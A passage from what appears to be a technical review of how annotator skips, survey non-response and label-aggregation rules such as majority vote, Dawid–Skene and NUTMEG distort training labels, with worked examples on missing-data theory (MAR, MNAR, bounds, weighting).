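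Marlin and colleagues consider the gap between the two sets of ratings, together with the questionnaire, to be compelling evidence against MAR. They don't treat the gap alone as proof of MNAR, because under MAR the chance that a rating is missing may depend on a listener's other ratings, which a simple comparison of star counts ignores. When predicting ratings of the random songs, a model that treated ratings as missing at random was off by 1.21 stars on average, compared with 0.71 for one that used the estimated chances. A conventional test on ratings held back from the database would have had the same bias as the training data.

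### Complaints that annotators left unlabelled

Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, recorded annotators' abstentions. They hired freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 3,000 news articles by topic, 3,000 complaints about financial services by product, and 3,000 film plots by genre. Ten people labelled every news article, ten labelled every complaint and nine labelled every film plot. Annotators who were unsure could abstain by entering 0.

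On average, annotators left 7.9 per cent of the complaints unlabelled, compared with 3.4 per cent of the news articles and 3.0 per cent of the film plots. Low accuracy doesn't explain this order, because annotators were most accurate on the complaints (79 per cent) and least accurate on the film plots (57 per cent). Different people worked on each task, so personal habits may explain some of the difference. Still, annotators clearly do not always abstain when they are likely to be wrong. For example, one news item reported that currency traders had turned pessimistic about the dollar. Its official topic was "world", but nine annotators chose "business", one chose "sports" and nobody abstained.

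*Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) examines 2,999 of the complaints, leaving out one whose text was missing. Individual annotators skipped between about 3 and 25 per cent of them. Given the overall skip rate of 7.9 per cent, the annotator who skipped the most accounts for nearly a third of all the skips.

Skipping also depended on how hard the complaint was. To measure difficulty, the researchers trained a classifier on other complaints and counted a complaint as harder the more evenly the classifier spread its probability over the six products. Annotators skipped 2.8 per cent of the tenth that the classifier found easiest and 17.3 per cent of the tenth it found hardest. Complaints that are hard for a classifier may not be hard for a person, but the relationship is strong enough to rule out MCAR. It also fits the Hemingway passages,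 where the annotator who left most of them blank tended to skip those on which the other two disagreed.

It is harder to establish whether these skips are MAR. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume that, for a given text, the chance of a skip does not depend on which product the complaint is actually about. Researchers could test that assumption, because the original database lists a product for every complaint, including the skipped ones. Offensive comments have no such record, because the missing answer is the annotator's own judgment.

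Dropping the skips changes the mix of this dataset only slightly. The hardest tenth of complaints still supplies about 9.0 per cent of the labels, and the easiest tenth about 10.6 per cent. The loss is more serious when each item has only one annotator, as in the MultiNLI training data, because a skip then removes the whole item. At the same skip rates, such a dataset would lose about 17 per cent of its hardest items and fewer than 3 per cent of its easiest.

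### Opinion surveys with unanswered questions

Large opinion surveys routinely record "don't know" and refusals, and researchers use these surveys to train and test language models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten language models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey on 47 questions about values and opinions. The survey covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024.

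The median respondent answered all 47 questions and the average was 45.4, so about 3.4 per cent of answers were missing. At least half of the respondents missed none, so the others missed at least three questions each on average.

Non-response was also concentrated in certain questions. It reached 14.9 per cent on the question about where people place themselves on a left-right scale, and 13.2 per cent on the question about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. It was below 10 per cent on every other question. The two high figures may reflect the questions' sensitivity, their difficulty, or both. Some people do not think of their politics in terms of left and right, and few can know how often anyone exaggerates such claims.

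These two possibilities call for different treatment. When a respondent hides a far-right or far-left position, a real answer is missing, and the data are MNAR if people in the centre are more willing to reply. But a respondent who has no position answers accurately by saying "don't know". Imputing a position would then invent an opinion, much as a forced choice can produce the unstable ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

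Wightman and colleagues made no adjustment for unanswered questions because there were relatively few. They used the survey's weights, but these correct for the kinds of people who decline the whole survey, not for those who skip a question. Personal details were missing more often, with income missing for 20.8 per cent of respondents.

The language models also declined some questions. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times, and the share of refusals or unusable replies ranged from 0.8 to 20.8 per cent across models. The main comparison left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Four of these were among the questions with the most human non-response, including the two on left-right placement and harassment claims. The published scores therefore don't measure how well the models match people on those two questions.

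### What happens to "don't know" in data for language models

One common treatment is to delete non-answers and rescale the rest. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, used it to test "silicon sampling", in which a language model answers a survey in the role of many invented respondents. They compared the results with ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a survey of 5,441 people. For each question, they removed codes such as "don't know", "refused" and "inapplicable", then divided the remaining shares by their total:

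p′_k = p_k / (1 − m),

where p_k is the share of all respondents who chose option k and m is the share removed. A respondent who skipped one question still counted on the others. The loss ranged from 0.3 to 13.7 per cent of respondents, depending on the question.

Suppose that in a poll of 1,000 people, 450 favour a policy, 413 oppose it and 137 don't know. Support is 45 per cent, but rescaling to leave out the 137 raises it to 52 per cent, which turns a minority into a majority. The second figure describes all 1,000 people only if the 137 would split in the same way as the rest. If they have no opinion, it describes only people who have one, which is a legitimate but different target. The model in Chapala and colleagues' study had no option to abstain, and they leave that option to future work.

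Another approach includes non-answers in what models predict. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) drew on 3,041 survey items and asked language models to estimate what percentage of a group chose each listed option. It then corrected the three smallest models' estimates, using a separate term for options such as "don't know" or "refused".

SubPOP, a dataset built to train models to predict survey results, also keeps at least some of these replies. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) took SubPOP's 3,229 training questions from the American Trends Panel, a regular US poll by the Pew Research Center. The target for each question is in effect a soft label for a whole group, such as people in the South. Their main example asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified. It has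 four substantive options and a fifth, "Refused", and the model learns to assign a probability to all five.

Refusals are rare in the examples that Suh and colleagues print, at about 1 per cent, but "not sure" can be common. One question was how well the people who design AI programs take account of the experiences and views of Asian adults. Among white respondents, about 29 per cent answered "very well" or "somewhat well" and 51 per cent were not sure. Dropping the "not sure" answers and refusals from SubPOP and rescaling the rest would have raised the 29 per cent to 59 per cent.

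The paper does not state a general rule for refusals, and its examples do not settle exactly how the project counted them. The shares printed for three questions add up to between 1.016 and 1.019 instead of 1, an excess of roughly twice the share of refusals. This is too small to matter much for training. The project's main measure of accuracy needs the options in order, for instance from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and "Refused" has no natural place on such a scale.

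A model trained on SubPOP learns that some people do not give a definite answer, whereas the benchmark in Chapala and colleagues' study includes only people who did. Scores from the two approaches are not directly comparable, especially on questions where many people are unsure.

### Paid annotators and sensitive content

There is much less evidence about paid annotators who skip abusive, sexual or political material, although content filters and chatbots depend on judgments of such material. News articles, financial complaints and film plots are mostly mild, and Totakura and colleagues told annotators to enter 0 when they were unsure, not when a text upset them. Survey respondents face sensitive questions, but they report their own views and seldom have to read much abuse.

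Annotators who are paid only for completed items have a reason to guess instead of skipping, so a missing judgment may be recorded as a careless answer. Annotators who can choose their tasks may avoid distressing ones entirely, which leaves no skips to count, just as LaunchCast had no record of what listeners thought of songs it never played them.

Even the direction of any bias is uncertain, because annotators can skip a comment out of disgust or indifference and the blank looks the same, as on comment 3. A project could investigate this by assigning comments at random, recording a reason for each skip, and later asking annotators to answer a random sample of the comments they skipped. But it could not fairly press people who had skipped a comment because it distressed them, and their answers may differ most from the rest.

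## What the mathematics says about combining labels

Suppose that every annotator answers every item they receive, so that information is lost only when the answers are combined. Suppose also that 30 per cent of potential annotators would call a certain kind of comment offensive and the other 70 per cent would call it acceptable. The aggregation rule then determines how much of the 30 per cent's view reaches the model, and for the simplest rules the amount is easy to calculate.

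### A view held by 30 per cent

If three annotators drawn at random judge each comment, majority vote records "offensive" when at least two of them hold the minority view. The chance that all three do is 0.3³, or 0.027, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 0.189. The minority view therefore becomes the label on 21.6 per cent of these comments instead of 30. For any odd number of annotators m and any share p of the population, the chance is

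ρ_m(p) = Σ C(m, i) p^i (1 − p)^(m−i), summed over i from (m + 1)/2 to m,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i annotators out of m.

| Share of the population holding the view | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 11 annotators | 51 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 40.7% | 36.7% | 24% |

Projects add annotators to make their labels more dependable, but each addition removes more of the minority view from the file. These figures assume a new set of annotators for each comment. If the same three people label the whole file, there is a 21.6 per cent chance that the minority view becomes the label on every such comment, and otherwise it appears on none.

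A model trained with cross-entropy loss learns to predict these shares. If the model can't tell a set of comments apart, and their labels put an average weight of q on "offensive", the average cross-entropy is smallest when the model gives each comment a probability q of being offensive. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions therefore approach q.

| What the training file holds | Probability of "offensive" that the model learns |
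|---|---|
| One random annotator's answer per comment | 30% |
| Soft labels from five annotators | 30% |
| Majority vote of five | 16.3% |
| Majority vote of five, without the comments that split three to two | 5.5% |

Hard labels do no damage here if each comes from a single random annotator, because 30 per cent of them will be "offensive". Majority voting lowers that figure. Dropping the comments with close votes lowers it most, although it looks cautious. This discards 44 per cent of the comments, and "offensive", as the minority label, rarely wins the rest by four votes to one or better.

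Soft labels keep the 30 per cent only on average. With three annotators, about a third of the comments get three "acceptable" answers and show no dissent at all. Nor does a better probability always change what a filter does. If the filter removes only comments above 50 per cent, it leaves these ones up whether the model gives them 30 per cent or 16. The difference matters if a moderator reviews everything above 20 per cent, or if somebody reads the probability as a measure of opinion. (The same arithmetic applies when annotators choose between two chatbot answers, although turning many such choices into one score adds difficulties of its own.)

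### Why more annotators make the probabilities worse

Real comments differ, and a model has to work out from their features how people will answer. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, a paper first circulated in 2022, analysed a simple version of this problem. They represent each item as a list of numbers x and assume that all annotators share one list of weights θ\*. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item a score z. Each annotator then independently answers "yes" with probability

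σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Annotators split evenly on an item with a score of 0 and agree more as the score moves away from 0. Classifying items requires only the direction of θ\*, which sets the boundary between "yes" and "no" items. Calibrated probabilities also depend on its length, which sets how quickly agreement grows away from the boundary.

Cheng and colleagues compared two estimates of θ\* from n items with m annotators each. They fitted logistic regression, the standard method for this kind of model, once to all n × m answers and once to the n majority votes. If the features follow a standard normal distribution, then as n grows, the estimate from all the answers converges to θ\*. The estimate from majority votes converges to a vector that points in the same direction as θ\* but is too long by a factor that grows in proportion to √m.

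The square root comes from averaging votes. Near the boundary, each annotator says "yes" with probability of about 1/2 + z/4. The share of "yes" votes among m annotators has that mean and a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m), so the chance of a "yes" majority is roughly Φ(√m z/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A panel of m annotators therefore behaves like one annotator who is about √m times as decisive, and logistic regression fits that annotator. If 60 per cent of people would call a comment offensive, the majority of a panel of 25 does so 85 per cent of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 does so 98 per cent of the time. A model trained on the panels' verdicts learns probabilities close to those.

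A researcher who has only the majority labels can't undo the distortion. Cheng and colleagues prove that the same labels could have come from a panel of a different size whose members were more or less decisive. A comment that gets the majority label "offensive" 85 per cent of the time might have been judged by 25 people who each lean slightly that way or by one person who leans strongly. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs to know both the number of annotators and how their agreement varies with the score.

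Majority voting also discards information about the boundary. With all m annotators' answers, the variance of the estimated direction shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but with majority votes it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Going from one annotator to 100 therefore cuts the variance about a hundredfold with all the answers and about tenfold with majority votes. On most items, a large panel's majority is almost certain to go one way, so the majority label gives little information about exactly where the boundary lies. Only items within about 1/√m of the boundary remain informative. The gap between the methods nearly closes when annotators are split almost evenly on most items, and widens when most items are easy.

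If the assumed curve σ is wrong, for example because annotators grow more certain at a different rate, the estimate from all the answers stops improving as annotators are added. The majority-vote estimate keeps improving at its slower rate, so with many annotators per item it can find the boundary more accurately, though its probabilities are still too extreme. Cheng and colleagues show that learning the curve from the data, or learning how reliable each annotator is, restores the faster rate. Their image experiments mostly fit the theory, but the two methods hardly differed on a full set of 10,000 pictures, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80 per cent of them.

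The assumptions exclude the kind of disagreement that matters most on contested questions. Every annotator has the same θ\*, so all of them would put the boundary in the same place, and each is more likely than not to answer on the correct side of it. Annotators can hesitate over an item or make a mistake, but no group of them can hold a different view, so there is no δ in the notation of Chew and colleagues. The results also cover only yes-or-no labels, a linear model and very large samples, with majority vote standing in for every aggregation rule. They show that majority voting distorts probabilities even when no annotator holds a minority opinion.

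### When majority vote is the best rule

If the 30 per cent in the opening calculation are simply mistaken, majority voting makes the labels more accurate. Three annotators who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time produce a majority label that is wrong 21.6 per cent of the time. In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use the same formula to weigh cleaner labels against more numerous ones. They conclude that training on separate answers is better when annotators make many errors or when each item has few annotators. If three annotators are each wrong 45 per cent of the time, their majority label is still wrong 42.5 per cent of the time, so voting gains little accuracy and reduces three labels to one.

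That is compatible with the finding that majority vote nearly catches up on hard problems, because Cheng and colleagues describe how fast the estimates improve as annotators are added, whereas Wei and colleagues compare upper limits on the error for a fixed number of annotators. A smaller upper limit is a better guarantee, but the actual error may not be smaller.

Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, make the strongest case for majority vote. They compare it with an oracle that knows how often annotators err and how common each class is, and always picks the more probable label. No rule that sees only the votes can make fewer errors on average. In the simplest version, each item has a true yes-or-no label, an odd number of annotators judge it independently, and all of them err with the same probability ϱ, which is below one half. If ν is the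 share of items whose true label is "no", majority vote matches the oracle on every item exactly when

ϱ < ν < 1 − ϱ.

The condition follows from the closest possible vote. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the true label is "yes" by (1 − ϱ)/ϱ, and each "no" divides them by the same amount, so the votes affect the odds only through their margin. With an odd number of annotators, the smallest margin is one vote. At that margin, the oracle's label differs from the majority's only if the winning label was so rare before the vote that it is still less likely than the other label.

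Suppose that 20 per cent of comments are offensive and that each of three annotators errs 30 per cent of the time. A two-to-one vote for "offensive" raises the odds that a comment is offensive from 0.25 to 0.58, a probability of only 37 per cent, so the oracle labels the comment acceptable. It labels a comment offensive only when all three annotators agree. In a simulation with this error rate and class balance, Purificato and colleagues found that majority vote recovered 78.6 per cent of the true labels and the oracle 84.1 per cent. The more accurate rule therefore overrules votes for a rare label even more often than majority vote does.

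If the classes are balanced, the condition always holds. On a real dataset with nearly equal classes and annotators who were right 64 per cent of the time, majority vote gave the same label as an approximate oracle on every item, and both were right on 94.2 per cent of items. When annotators miss one class more often than the other, the condition is more complicated and depends on the number of annotators.

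"Optimal" here means recovering a true label that the theorem assumes exists. If classes are balanced and a view expressed in 30 per cent of answers is counted as error, the rule that removes that view is optimal by definition. The theorem also requires each annotator to be right more often than wrong. Someone who consistently rejects the majority's answer on one kind of comment would count as always wrong on those comments. Purificato and colleagues leave such "adversarial" annotators to future work.

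Majority vote can also fail when a true answer exists but annotators share a prejudice. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that depend on a sensitive feature of the item, such as the race of the person it describes. It measures the difference in how often two groups of items receive a given label. If annotators' biases run in the same direction, majority vote "acts as a bias accumulator rather than a filter" while the panel is small.

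Suppose annotators independently call 60 per cent of harmless comments in one dialect offensive and 40 per cent in another. The gap is 20 percentage points with one annotator, but majority voting widens it to 37 points with five annotators and 51 with eleven. Adding annotators helps only if enough of them are competent on both groups of comments. In the worst case, where everyone else is always wrong, annotators who are right 80 per cent of the time must make up more than 62.5 per cent of the panel.

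Singer and colleagues find that an optimal weighted vote needs much less, because even an annotator who is usually wrong is informative once their error rate is known, though in practice nobody knows those rates in advance.

### Estimating the truth and the annotators together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate error rates from the answers alone. They were concerned with patient records, where several clinicians may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their method gives each annotator i a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C_i(k, l) is the chance that the annotator answers l when the truth is k. The method then works as follows:

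1. Start with a guess at the truth for every item, usually the share of votes for each label. If four of five annotators chose "offensive", the item starts as 80 per cent likely to be offensive.
2. Treat those probabilities as fractional counts and fill in each annotator's confusion matrix. An annotator who often answers "acceptable" on items that are probably offensive gets a high error rate for that class. The average probability of class k across all items gives its overall frequency, π_k.
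3. Estimate the truth again. The probability that item j belongs to class k is now proportional to π_k multiplied by C_i(k, l_ij) for every annotator i who answered it, where l_ij is the answer that annotator gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Multiplying the entries in step 3 assumes that annotators err independently given the true label, so two annotators who make the same mistake for the same reason count as two separate pieces of evidence. The independence assumption looks doubtful in some current uses. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for instance, merges the answers of two language models this way, and such models may well share mistakes, though the study starts the procedure from 400 human labels.

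Dawid–Skene works well when each item has one true label and annotators differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five answers per item, majority vote recovered 87.3 per cent of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 94.4 per cent. Dawid–Skene's lead shrank to 3.0–3.5 points when mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones. It grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators made more errors on one class than on the other, because a confusion matrix can represent that difference, unlike a vote count.

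Purificato and colleagues report much worse results for Dawid–Skene on some real datasets. On one with two balanced classes, it was right 50 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for majority vote. On another with ten classes, it was right 10 per cent of the time. Guessing would produce the same scores, so a faulty implementation seems more likely than a weakness in the method.

### A consistent minority that loses weight

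*VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, used Dawid–Skene so that "systematically unreliable annotators are automatically down-weighted". This makes sense when annotators are judging whether a dog is audible in a clip. On contested items, however, the method can also treat an annotator who consistently holds a minority view as unreliable.

Suppose that the five annotators from the invented grid now judge twelve new comments, using only "acceptable" and "offensive".

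| Comments | Ada, Ben and Cleo | Dan and Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Four threats | offensive | offensive |
| Four greetings | acceptable | acceptable |
| Four jokes about an accent | acceptable | offensive |

Dan and Eve make no careless mistakes and apply the same standard throughout. Dawid–Skene starts from the vote shares, so each accent joke begins with a 40 per cent chance of being offensive. The estimates then change as follows.

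| Round | Ada, Ben and Cleo: chance of passing an offensive comment | Dan and Eve: chance of flagging an acceptable comment | Estimated chance that an accent joke is offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 40% |
| 1 | 29% | 38% | 13% |
| 2 | 11% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Final | 0% | 50% | 0% |

In the first round, the method rates the three annotators who agree with each other as slightly more reliable. It then treats the jokes as less likely to be offensive, so it rates Dan and Eve as less reliable in the next round. It ends up rating Dan and Eve as no better than a coin toss on acceptable comments, and the estimated labels no longer show the disagreement over accent jokes.

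Dawid–Skene also applies its low rating of Dan and Eve to other items. Suppose that another accent joke goes only to Ada, Dan and Eve. Majority vote would label it offensive by two to one. If we add half an answer to each cell of Dawid–Skene's confusion matrices, a common kind of adjustment that avoids error rates of exactly zero, Dan's and Eve's "offensive" answers each multiply the odds that the joke is offensive by only 1.8, while Ada's "acceptable" divides them by 9.4. Since a third of the earlier comments counted as offensive, the estimated chance that the joke is offensive is 15 per cent, and Dawid–Skene labels it "acceptable". Dawid–Skene can therefore overrule a minority even when enough of its members happen to receive the same item to win a majority vote.

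The twelve comments suggest that Dan and Eve aren't answering at random. If each tossed a coin to decide whether to flag each of the eight acceptable comments, they would have only a 1 in 256 chance of matching on all of them. But the method has no quantity to represent a view that only some annotators share. Xu and Jurgens point out that models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators rather than ambiguous items.

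Training on the method's probabilities instead of its final labels also doesn't help preserve minority views, because the probabilities measure doubt about a single correct answer rather than the share of people who would choose each one. For the accent jokes, the vote share is 40 per cent but the Dawid–Skene probability is zero. Cheng and colleagues did find that these probabilities gave a more accurate image classifier than the hard labels, but in a test with simulated annotators and a known truth.

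### A separate truth for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate carelessness from a shared view by using annotators' backgrounds. Their method allows each group of annotators to have its own correct answer to an item. It builds on MACE, an earlier method that assumes a single correct answer and estimates how often each annotator ignores it. Ivey and colleagues assume that answers arise in the following way:

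1. Each item has one true label for each group, and before anyone answers, all labels are equally likely.
2. Each annotator has a competence θ, the chance that they make a genuine attempt at an item.
3. An annotator who makes a genuine attempt always gives their own group's true label.
4. An annotator who does not is "spamming", and answers according to a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. They may still be right by luck.

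The software estimates the group labels and annotator competences that best explain the answers. If the file records that Dan and Eve belong to one group and the other three to another, each group can have its own true label for the accent jokes, and the disagreement doesn't lower anyone's estimated competence. If Dan had objected but Eve had sided with the others, the method would tend to treat Dan's answers as spam.

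Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 500 items, five answers per item and 150 annotators, about 80 per cent of them in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority. The two groups held opposite views on a chosen share of the items, which they call divisive. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related methods recovered the majority's labels well but got more of the minority's wrong as divisive items became more common, because these methods give each item a single label, which can't be right for both groups when they disagree. NUTMEG recovered most labels for both groups, but was less accurate for the minority.

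NUTMEG's competence scores also correlated at 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues plausibly argue that older methods can make good annotators look poor, but the correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups. A correlation would also stay the same if every minority annotator's score fell by an equal amount, so it does not show how much a method underrated them.

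Recovering a small group's labels takes many more answers per item. In a further simulation, annotators spammed on 10 per cent of items and 20 per cent of items were divisive. For a minority of 30 per cent, NUTMEG recovered the group's labels with 92 per cent accuracy from five answers per item. For a minority of 10 per cent, it needed more than 15 answers per item to reach the same accuracy. With five random annotators per item, 59 per cent of items get no answer from a 10 per cent group. NUTMEG can fill such a gap using the group's answers to other items on which the remaining groups gave the same labels, but the result is a guess at a view that nobody from the group expressed. Copying the majority's true labels would already be right for the minority on the 80 per cent of items that were not divisive, which makes the 92 per cent less impressive.

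NUTMEG tended to overestimate disagreement between groups when there was very little and underestimate it when there was a great deal. More spam made both errors worse. A project using NUTMEG could therefore report a difference between groups that hardly exists.

NUTMEG also assumes that the file records the right groups. It treats an annotator whose view doesn't fit their group the way Dawid–Skene treated Dan and Eve. In *Who and What?*, demographic categories predicted individual answers poorly, so this is a serious limitation. On real ratings, training on NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of how groups rated politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, perhaps because people disagreed about offensiveness as much within groups as between them.

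Ivey and colleagues suggest that software could instead group annotators by how they answer, but they have not tested this. Such grouping would avoid collecting personal data and might put Dan and Eve together whatever their age or race. It might also put together several people who click "acceptable" on everything to finish quickly, and NUTMEG would then treat their habit as a point of view.

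## What the mathematics says about missing answers

The calculations about combining labels assumed that everyone answers. Now suppose that 100 annotators read the same text, and 40 find it offensive while 60 do not. Half of those who find it offensive skip it, as do a tenth of the others. The project receives 20 "offensive" answers, 54 "not offensive" answers and 26 blanks.

| Treatment of the blanks | Calculation | Share "offensive" |
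|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 20 / 74 | 27% |
| Fill them with the majority answer | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Weight the answers by the true response rates | (20 / 0.5) / (20 / 0.5 + 54 / 0.9) | 40% |

Deleting the missing answers gives the right share only if the 26 annotators who skipped would have split like the 74 who answered. Filling the gaps with the majority answer assumes that none of the 26 found the text offensive. The last row uses inverse-probability weighting, which weights each answer by one divided by the probability that someone with that opinion responds. Each "offensive" answer therefore counts twice, once for the annotator who gave it and once for another who skipped. The method recovers the true share here because the example includes the response rates, which a real project would not have.

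### When skips can be ignored

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may leave the process behind the gaps out of the model. The argument needs one model for the answers, f(y | θ), and another for who responds, g(r | y, φ), where r is 1 for each answer given and 0 for each skip. If y_obs are the answers on file and y_mis the missing ones, the likelihood of everything the analyst sees is

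L(θ, φ) = Σ f(y_obs, y_mis | θ) g(r | y_obs, y_mis, φ),

summed over every possible set of missing answers. If the data are MAR, g has the same value whatever the missing answers are, so it moves outside the sum:

L(θ, φ) = g(r | y_obs, φ) f(y_obs | θ).

Rubin's other condition is that θ and φ are distinct, meaning that knowing one would not rule out any value of the other. The first factor then carries no information about θ, so the analyst can drop it. *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2012) gives the same derivation for a grid of people and the items they rate, which has the same form as an annotation file.

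In the example, θ is the share who find the text offensive, and π₁ and π₀ are the response rates of those who do and those who don't. The likelihood is

L = (θπ₁)²⁰ × ((1 − θ)π₀)⁵⁴ × (θ(1 − π₁) + (1 − θ)(1 − π₀))²⁶.

If both rates equal π, this becomes θ²⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁴ × π⁷⁴(1 − π)²⁶. Only the factor θ²⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁴ contains θ, and it peaks at θ = 20/74, the same estimate as deleting the missing answers gives. If the rates differ, the last bracket of the original expression depends on both θ and the rates, so the response term can no longer be ignored when estimating θ.

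Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, worry that people read "ignorable" as permission to forget about the missing data. Even under MAR, an analyst still has to use whatever part of the record explains the gaps. Suppose the text insults a group to which 39 of the 100 annotators belong. Of these, 30 find it offensive, as do 10 of the other 61. Two thirds of the 39 skip the text whatever they think of it, and everybody else answers. The totals are the same as before:

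| | "Offensive" | "Not offensive" | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted group (39) | 10 | 3 | 26 |
| Everyone else (61) | 10 | 51 | 0 |

These data are MAR given group membership, yet deletion still gives 27 per cent because it leaves 13 answers from the targeted group instead of 39. If the file records membership, the analyst can see that a third of the group responded and count each of their answers three times, which gives 40 "offensive" answers out of 100. But these weights would be wrong if the group's most offended members skipped more often than the rest.

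### What the answers alone can show

Without a record that explains the skips, the analyst would have to learn the response rates from the answers. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, show why this fails. The share of people who hold opinion y is α(y)/π(y), where α(y) is the share of the whole sample who gave that answer and π(y) is the response rate among people who hold it. In the file, α is 0.20 for "offensive" and 0.54 for "not offensive". The only constraint on π is that the resulting shares add up to 1, and many pairs of rates satisfy it.

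| Response rate of those who find the text offensive | Response rate of those who do not | Share who find it offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.5% | 20% |
| 74% | 74% | 27% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 43.5% | 100% | 46% |

Every row predicts 20 answers of one kind, 54 of the other and 26 blanks, so the likelihood is equally high for all rows, even though the second has no selective skipping and the third has a great deal. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) states that MAR and MNAR cannot be distinguished using the observed data. Analysts have to argue for one or the other from what they know about why people skipped.

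The first and last rows give the lowest and highest shares that the data allow. The share is 20 per cent if none of the 26 would have said "offensive", and 46 per cent if all of them would have. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) derives from the law of total probability that the gap between these bounds always equals the share of missing answers. Recruiting 100,000 annotators who behave in the same way would not change the bounds, because the blanks would grow along with the answers. Filling the blanks with the majority answer, which can look like a neutral default, gives the lower bound of 20 per cent.

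The bounds are still enough to determine the majority label. Even if all 26 missing answers were "offensive", that answer would have only 46 per cent, so the majority label would be "not offensive". This holds whenever the leading answer is ahead by more votes than there are blanks. The soft label, however, could be anything from 0.20 to 0.46.

Manski considers MAR rarely credible when researchers only observe who responds, and counts its routine use as a form of "incredible certitude". In the 1970s, the statistician William Cochran complained that bounds are too wide to be useful. Manski prefers to add defensible assumptions and see how much each one narrows the range. For example, if annotators who find the text offensive are at least as likely to skip it as the others, the range for the share who find it offensive narrows to between 27 and 46 per cent.

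Recording the reason for each skip can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied HIV prevalence in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection unrelated to anyone's HIV status. Similarly, if 5 of the 26 blanks came from pages that failed to load, the analyst can set them aside. The range is then 20/95 to 41/95, or 21 to 43 per cent.

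Chen and colleagues narrow the range with predictions from a language model, without assuming the predictions are right. Suppose a model reads each annotator's earlier comments and flags those it expects to be offended. It flags 16 of the 20 who answered "offensive" (80 per cent), 9 of the 54 who gave the other answer (17 per cent) and 17 of the 26 who skipped. Counting the skippers' flags as answers would give a total of 37 per cent offended. But if the model's error rates are the same for skippers as for respondents with the same opinion, 17 flags mean that 20 of the 26 skippers were offended and 6 weren't, which brings the total back to 40 per cent.

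With a five-point rating and a yes-or-no flag, the same reasoning usually gives a range instead of a single figure. In tests on real customer-service conversations with partly simulated data, it narrowed the range by about 89 per cent. But the assumption about error rates could easily fail for annotators, because people whose earlier comments make their views obvious may also rarely skip.

*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the rest of the grid, estimating a missing cell from people who did answer that item. It finds the weighted mix of those people that best reproduces the absent person's other answers, then applies the same weights to those people's answers to the item. Unlike weighting, this method can work even when a cell had no chance of containing an answer. It requires that a few underlying traits account for everyone's expected answers,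 and that skipping is unrelated to whatever those traits leave unexplained. The second requirement can't be tested, and the method doesn't cover an annotator whose outlook no mix of the others can reproduce.

### Opinion on a text and prediction from its features

All of this concerns how opinion divides on one text. A classifier has a different job, which is to predict a label Y from a text's features X, and deletion can be harmless for that job even when it badly distorts the overall share of labels. By Bayes' rule, the labels that survive deletion follow

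P(Y | X, answered) = P(Y | X) × P(answered | X, Y) / P(answered | X).

If skipping depends only on the features, the last two probabilities are equal and cancel out. The remaining texts are then unrepresentative, but their labels relate to their features in the same way as in the full set.

Suppose a file has equal numbers of mild and graphic texts, with one annotator for each text. Annotators would call 10 per cent of the mild texts offensive and 70 per cent of the graphic ones, or 40 per cent overall. They answer every mild text but skip 90 per cent of the graphic ones, regardless of the label they would have given. Only 15 per cent of the collected labels are then "offensive". A model that can give the two kinds of text different probabilities still learns 10 and 70 per cent, given enough data.

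Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that no method does better here by more than a constant factor than ordinary maximum likelihood, which is what training with cross-entropy amounts to. "Well-specified" means that the true relation between features and labels is one the model can represent. Their upper limit on the extra error is proportional to

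Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

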